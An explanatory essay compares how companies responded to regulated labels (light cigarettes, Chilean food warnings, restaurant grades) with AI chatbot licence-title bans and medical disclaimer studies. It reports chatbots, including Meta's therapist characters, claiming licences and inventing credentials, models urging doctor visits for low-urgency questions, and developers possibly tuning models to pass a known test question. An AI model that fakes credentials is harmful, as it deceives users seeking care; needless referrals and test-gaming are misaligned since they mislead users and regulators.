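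For the man on warfarin, the most useful warning would be "Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take warfarin." But a chatbot that can add this sentence should also be able to avoid recommending the dose. The problem is harder when he hasn't mentioned warfarin, or when the chatbot fails to take account of what he said earlier. Medicine packets state a condition and leave readers to decide whether it applies to them. A chatbot could do the same with "If you take a blood thinner, ask a pharmacist before taking this." People who don't take one can carry on, so the warning should lead readers to reject far fewer good answers than general wariness does. A trial would still have to test whether people who do take one stop and ask.

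## What companies change when a label or claim is regulated

A labeling rule can protect even people who never read labels if it leads companies to change what they sell. Critics of claim-based rules doubt that this happens. Nobody has properly tested this with chatbots, but governments have regulated the wording on cigarettes and food for decades, and researchers have measured how manufacturers responded. Cigarette makers changed the name and kept the product, while food makers often changed the recipe, at least where that was cheap.

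### "Light" cigarettes

American tobacco companies began promoting "light" cigarettes after the Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Small holes in the filter let in air, so a machine that smokes the cigarette measures less tar and nicotine. Many smokers compensate by covering the holes, puffing harder or smoking more. Light cigarettes were no less harmful than others, but many people switched to them instead of quitting.

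The word "Light" itself helped to sell cigarettes. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, a review of research on such labels, describes a study in which 397 smokers saw two packs of the same brand, one marked "Light" and the other "Full flavour". 62 percent said they would buy the "Light" pack.

A federal law banned "light", "mild", "low" and similar terms from June 2010. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and the ultra-light version became Marlboro Silver. Alpert et al. (2017) checked whether the cigarettes changed too, using the filter ventilation reports that manufacturers file in Massachusetts. Ventilation is the main physical difference between light and regular cigarettes. It rose by 1.4 percentage points in the light brands and did not measurably change in the ultra-lights, so the renamed brands kept roughly the same ventilation levels as before.

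In an earlier survey by the same team, 92 percent of smokers said they could easily identify their brand, and 68 percent correctly named the colour of its pack. The ban had no detectable effect on the market share of low-tar cigarettes.

The results of one national survey fit this less well. The share of smokers who reported smoking full-flavour cigarettes rose from 39.7 percent in 2010 to 43.8 percent in 2011, after rising by only about 0.6 points a year since 2005. Alpert et al. found no effect of the ban after adjusting for existing trends and smokers' backgrounds, which is debatable given the size of the jump. But market shares did not shift to match, so some smokers may have started calling their cigarettes full-flavour without changing what they smoked.

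Their study also reports that the decline in cigarettes smoked per person slowed by 37 percent after the ban. That is weak evidence against the ban, because a large federal tax rise in 2009 had pushed consumption down before the ban.

The FDA tried to treat a renamed cigarette as a new product that needed its approval. Cigarette makers sued, and a federal court held that only a physical change to the cigarette could trigger that review, so renaming Marlboro Lights did not make it a new product. A new claim can, however, turn an app into a medical device.

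### What happened to smokers' beliefs

Legislators wanted the ban to correct a false belief, so it could have succeeded even if no cigarette changed. *Impact of the removal of misleading terms on cigarette pack* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2011) compared smokers in the UK, Australia and Canada, where the terms disappeared from packs between 2003 and 2007, with smokers in the United States, which had not yet acted. False beliefs about light cigarettes became less common in all four countries between 2002 and 2009. The UK and Australia had a marked but temporary extra drop after the terms were removed, while Canada had none. From Canadian data alone, the ban might have appeared to cause a decline that also occurred in the United States.

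Thailand had a better result. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* reports that fewer Thai smokers believed light cigarettes were less harmful after the country's 2007 ban, and that this belief declined most among poorer and less educated people. The study had no comparison country, so it can't show that the ban caused the decline.

The effect may also take a generation to appear. In *Perceptions of Marlboro Gold and Silver among Youth and Young Adults*, Seidenberg and colleagues surveyed 4,074 American tobacco users aged 15 to 24 more than a decade after the ban. Respondents rated Marlboro Gold as no less harmful than Marlboro Red, and under 5 percent of the smokers used a term like "lights" for the Gold pack. They did think Gold was easier to inhale and Silver was less addictive than Red. The old word had largely stopped influencing people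 who grew up without it, but the feel of the product still misled some of them.

A replacement claim can mislead fewer people and still mislead many. After FDA warnings, some companies changed "additive-free" on their packs to "tobacco & water". In *Decoding consumers' interpretations of 'additive-free' and 'tobacco & water' cigarette advertising claims*, Weiger, Gratale and colleagues (2025) showed American adults one of the two claims and asked what it meant. On packs of Natural American Spirit, 47.7 percent thought "additive-free" meant fewer chemicals or harmful ingredients, compared with 27.2 percent for "tobacco & water". Similarly, if a company renamed its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion", fewer users might think they were getting therapy, but many still might.

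This kind of substitution is a familiar tactic. *The policy implementation playbook* (Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 308 sources on how tobacco companies respond once a policy is in force. Of the 25 sources on bans of misleading descriptions, 16 reported circumvention, nearly always through colours and other design features. Of the 42 sources on compulsory health warnings, 16 reported token compliance, such as warnings that buyers could remove or barely see. An AI disclosure in small grey print under a chat box would be a similar form of token compliance. The review only included reports of companies undermining policies, so it can't show how often they simply comply.

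### Food labels that changed recipes

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries. People who saw labels consumed about 7 percent fewer calories. In response to labeling, manufacturers cut artificial trans fat in their products by 64 percent and sodium by 9 percent, but these estimates rest on only three and four studies, respectively.

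Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), an announcement of the results, adds that labels had no significant effect on how much sugar, saturated fat or total calories makers put in their products, though few studies had examined this. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are both additives, and that additives may be easier to change than what a food naturally contains.

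Even with the trans-fat label, companies could list "0 grams" on foods that contained trans fat, because American rules let them round anything below half a gram per serving down to zero. Clapp, Curtis and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012*, examined 4,340 top-selling foods and found that 9 percent still contained partially hydrogenated oils, the main industrial source of trans fat. Of those, 84 percent listed "0 grams" of trans fat per serving. The FDA largely closed this loophole in 2015 by withdrawing the oils' status as generally safe, which in effect banned them.

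Chile has the best-studied warning labels. Since 2016, packaged foods that exceed set limits have had to carry black stop signs saying "high in" sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. The government tightened the limits in 2018 and 2019. Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) applied the final limits to best-selling products from both before and after the law in *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*. The share of products over at least one limit fell from 70.8 percent before the law to 52.5 percent in 2020. Among liquids, it fell from 51.9 to 26.1 percent.

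Rebolledo and colleagues had no comparison country and don't claim to prove that the law caused the change. Schools also can't sell foods that carry the stop signs, and makers can't advertise those foods to young children, so a cereal maker had reasons to avoid the label even if shoppers ignored it.

The pattern of recipe changes is good evidence that the law mattered. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found many products bunched just under the limits. When the limits tightened, makers changed their recipes again to bring products down further in the categories where that was cheap. A general shift in taste towards healthier food wouldn't produce that pattern.

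The same study shows that whether companies reformulate a product depends heavily on how hard the product is to change. Makers reformulated virtually every yogurt that had been above the limits, but only 5 percent of the cookies. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble.

Shoppers responded mainly when a label gave them new information. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), an earlier study of breakfast cereals, found that demand for cereals people had wrongly thought healthy fell 40 percent, relative to unlabelled ones, once they carried a stop-sign label. Demand for cereals that everybody knew to be sugary fell only slightly and temporarily. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine likewise gives most of them little new information.

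Their economic model also estimates the effect of the makers' response. Consumers gained 70 percent more from the labels when makers could change recipes and prices than when makers did nothing. In the model, the best limit overall was lower than the best limit for informing shoppers, and it gave makers a stronger incentive to respond. Moving to the lower limit cut sugar intake by a further 38 percent. A regulator who designs a label only to inform shoppers can therefore miss much of its potential effect.

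Many labels have not led companies to change what they sell. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review covering 26 articles on reformulation, found that labels that rate a food, such as traffic lights, were almost always associated with some change in recipes. The two studies of labels that only list numbers found no change. But rating the food isn't always enough. New York City required chain restaurants to put a warning icon beside very salty dishes, and *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* cites an evaluation that found no fewer such dishes on menus about a year later.

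### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display at the entrance. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. The grades became the standard example of a disclosure that changes what businesses do.

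In 2019, Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and two colleagues challenged the result on illness. They found that a salmonella outbreak had raised hospital admissions in southern California before the grades began, so the later fall in admissions largely reflected the end of the outbreak. With more data, they found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Ho had earlier found severe grade inflation in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A.

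The rise in inspection scores may still be real. But a restaurant can raise its score by fixing whatever inspectors check, or by getting a more generous inspector, and neither necessarily prevents food poisoning. A graded label for chatbots would carry the same risk. If the test always included a question about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, developers could make sure their models answered it correctly without improving their answers about other dangerous drug combinations.

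### Why yogurt changed and Marlboro didn't

| Rule | What it depends on | Cheapest way to comply | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on "light" | A word | A new name | Almost nothing |
| Trans-fat labels | Grams per serving | A different oil, or less than half a gram | Large cut |
| Chile's labels, yogurt | Sugar and other limits | A sweetener | Nearly all labelled products changed |
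| Chile's labels, cookies | The same limits | Accept the label | 5 percent changed |
| Los Angeles grades | Inspection score | Fix what inspectors check | Scores rose; effect on illness doubtful |

The Chilean limits depend on a food's nutritional content, which an outsider can measure and a new name doesn't change. A solid food with more than 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams is over the final limit, whatever the maker calls it. American regulators could measure filter ventilation too, but Congress based this rule on the words.

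Competition made the food labels more effective, because a shopper who saw a stop-sign label on one cereal could choose an unlabelled one from the same shelf. Los Angeles diners could also choose a restaurant with a better grade. Smokers had nothing to compare after a ban on the word "light", because every company dropped the word on the same day.

Of these differences, cost probably matters most. Chile's yogurts and cookies carried the same stop signs in the same shops, and only the yogurts changed much. (Cookies may also have started further above the limits, which would make them harder to fix.)

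A ban on AI systems claiming a medical licence resembles the "light" ban in most respects, since it restricts wording without ranking products or measuring the quality of the advice. Unlike the "light" ban, it covers words that the product itself generates, so a company can't comply just by changing the packaging. Stopping a model from claiming a licence is still a fairly small change, like replacing sugar with a sweetener, while making its advice on medicines reliable is much more like reformulating a cookie. On this evidence, the ban should reduce false claims to a licence but have little effect on the advice.

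### Counting disclaimers in chatbots

Chatbots now give fewer medical disclaimers, though the charge that disclaimers are boilerplate might lead one to expect more. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked each model 500 health questions, based on common internet searches, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025.

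The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline is still clear among OpenAI's models alone. The rate was 16.5 percent for GPT-4, 14.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

Disclaimers were always rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, where a patient taking warfarin might have wanted one. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3 percent of its answers in this category, compared with 81 percent of those about mental health. The 2023 models never included one in this category, so such a patient had almost no disclaimers to lose.

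The study's average for medical images, 1.05 percent in 2025, doesn't fit its own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 26.9 percent of its answers about mammograms, 68.8 percent of those about chest X-rays and 26.0 percent of those about skin. The other three models almost never did. A simple average of the four is about 10 percent. That would still be a fall from 19.6 percent in 2023, but a much smaller one, with nearly all the remaining disclaimers coming from one company. (The same check on the 2025 figure for written questions gives the published number.)

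Studies also differ on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not advice to see a doctor. Researchers at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, counted such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). In July 2025 they put 227 questions from real patients to four models and scored each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to get medical help. Of the 908 answers, 97 percent indicated that the user should consult a professional.

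Grok 3, made by xAI, appears in both studies. It gave no disclaimers about its limits in the first, but in the second, 89 percent of its answers told the user, plainly or urgently, to see somebody, which is what a disclaimer is supposed to encourage. The lack of disclaimers in the first study therefore doesn't show that Grok 3 had stopped being cautious.

The two sets of questions differ, which explains part of the gap. The Charité team kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone about them, and a doctor's visit is a natural suggestion in those cases. Someone asking whether two pills can be taken together may just need a yes or no. The team also used GPT-4o to score the answers, and for some of the models its scores agreed only moderately with those of two doctors.

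The advice to see a doctor wasn't always useful either. The raters judged a third of the questions to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with. GPT-4o, Claude and Grok usually recommended an appointment for these anyway. All four models recommended a doctor more strongly as urgency rose, so the advice gave users some indication of how urgent a problem was. But users who are told to see a doctor about every rash have less reason to follow that advice when a problem is serious.

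Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times. No comparable count seems to exist for the models on sale in December 2026.

### Why disclaimers faded and may return

Developers don't publish the training decisions behind such changes, so the reasons are partly guesswork. They train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters are unlikely to favor a paragraph that appears in every answer. A company also has less need for a disclaimer in each answer if it already displays a fixed warning under the chat box that the chatbot makes mistakes. No law required general chatbots to include disclaimers in health answers, so product teams who found them tiresome were free to drop them.

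Better models may need fewer warnings too. Sharma and colleagues found that image models with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to have fewer disclaimers (correlation -0.64). But accuracy rose over the same years for many reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because answers had improved.

Title bans give companies a new reason to restore disclaimers. Lawyers who advise on these laws commonly recommend clear disclaimers, although AB 489 doesn't require any. A line saying "I'm an AI, not a clinician" makes it harder to argue that the chatbot implied a licensed human was replying. The line costs very little to add and the company can show it to a licensing board, but it wouldn't excuse a chatbot that went on to call itself a doctor.

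Critics could therefore be right about a law that never mentions disclaimers. If the rate of disclaimers in health answers rises again in 2027 while the advice stays the same, title bans will have led companies to add boilerplate to protect themselves, much as they put warnings on ladders.

### OpenAI's policy and Meta's therapists

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published new usage policies that forbid using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some social media users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the restriction was not new and that the model's behaviour was unchanged. An earlier policy had set a similar limit for developers who build on OpenAI's models.

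OpenAI's policy restricts what customers may do but doesn't stop the model from giving the advice. Under a literal reading, a man who asks ChatGPT whether he can take ibuprofen with his warfarin may be breaking OpenAI's terms if he gets a good answer. Ten weeks later, the company launched ChatGPT Health, which is designed to tailor answers to a user's records.

This is a very clear example of the boilerplate charge, since OpenAI restated a restriction on licensed advice and said openly that its product would carry on as before. But no new law forced the change in wording, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to one. Singhal was well placed to know whether the product had changed, but his statement isn't a measurement, and nobody appears to have published answers to the same questions from before and after that date.

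Meta changed what its chatbots said about their credentials, but the fix was incomplete. In April 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that user-created therapist characters on Instagram claimed to be licensed and invented credentials when asked. Some weeks later, it found such characters giving a stock reply that they weren't licensed but could offer a space to talk. In a complaint to regulators that June, the Consumer Federation of America described a character that still claimed a licence, although its creator had set it up without one.

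Meta appears to have made this change before any of the AI title bans took effect, probably because of press coverage and perhaps also because of worry about older laws on unlicensed practice. The change was narrow. The characters more often answered truthfully when users asked about their credentials, which is an improvement, but they kept acting as therapists. A title ban might well lead other companies to make the same change without changing how their characters behave otherwise.

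### How to test a title ban

No published study isolates the effect of an AI title ban on what chatbots do. The closest evidence is a small test by Spotlight PA, in which five companion chatbots claimed to hold Pennsylvania licences five months after California's ban took effect. At most, this suggests that those companies had not thoroughly fixed the problem nationwide.

A comparison of one chatbot before and after a ban would be easy to misread, because chatbots change all the time for other reasons. Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) found incidental evidence of this in *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*. They work for a foundation that promotes homeopathy, and their main results are of little medical interest, but they gave four free chatbots 100 sets of case notes in the summer of 2025 and recorded the dates. One chatbot refused to recommend a remedy ten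 times, mostly on 17–18 June and 12–13 August. Another refused a case on 12 August that it had answered four days earlier.

Illinois had banned AI therapy at the start of that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August. The timing makes the law a plausible cause of the refusals, but a new model, a new safety filter or chance could equally explain them.

A better study would also follow chatbots that the ban doesn't cover. The researchers would record whether each chatbot claims a licence and, separately, whether it gives the man on warfarin a dose of ibuprofen without a warning. Suppose they got these results:

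| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a licence, covered | 40% | 5% | -35 points |
| Claims a licence, not covered | 40% | 30% | -10 points |
| Gives the dose without a warning, covered | 20% | 12% | -8 points |
| Gives the dose without a warning, not covered | 20% | 12% | -8 points |

The chatbots not covered by the ban show what would probably have happened without it. Subtracting their change from the covered chatbots' change gives the ban's effect, a 25-point drop in false claims and no effect on dosing. Without this comparison, an 8-point improvement in safety that came from better models would have looked like an effect of the ban.

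To detect an effect of 10 points reliably, the researchers would need roughly 800 conversations in each group at each date, which a script could run in a day or two. The number of companies is a more serious constraint. If the covered group has eight products, an unrelated update to one of them can shift the result, and running more conversations won't help. The researchers should repeat the test every week for some months before and after the date and note every new model version. They should also test an openly downloadable model that they keep unchanged, because any change in its score would mean the grading had drifted.

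Finding chatbots that a ban doesn't cover can be hard, because a company may apply one state's rule nationwide. Accounts in other states would then change too, and comparing against them would understate the ban's effect. Versions sold abroad might make a better comparison. Testers should also use the same apps as the public, since developer access often bypasses an app's own instructions and filters. Sharma and colleagues looked back to 2022 using old models that developers keep available, but nobody can now open Replika as it was in December 2025, so it's probably too late to build a good baseline for AB 489.

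Researchers will have another chance to see what companies change when New York's law on chatbots for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law restricts conduct as well as claims, so it can't show what a ban on titles alone would do. It could still show whether companies stop their chatbots from posing as humans or therapists only for minors in New York, only in the exact words the law mentions, or throughout the product. Researchers have less than four weeks left to record how the chatbots behave before the law takes effect.
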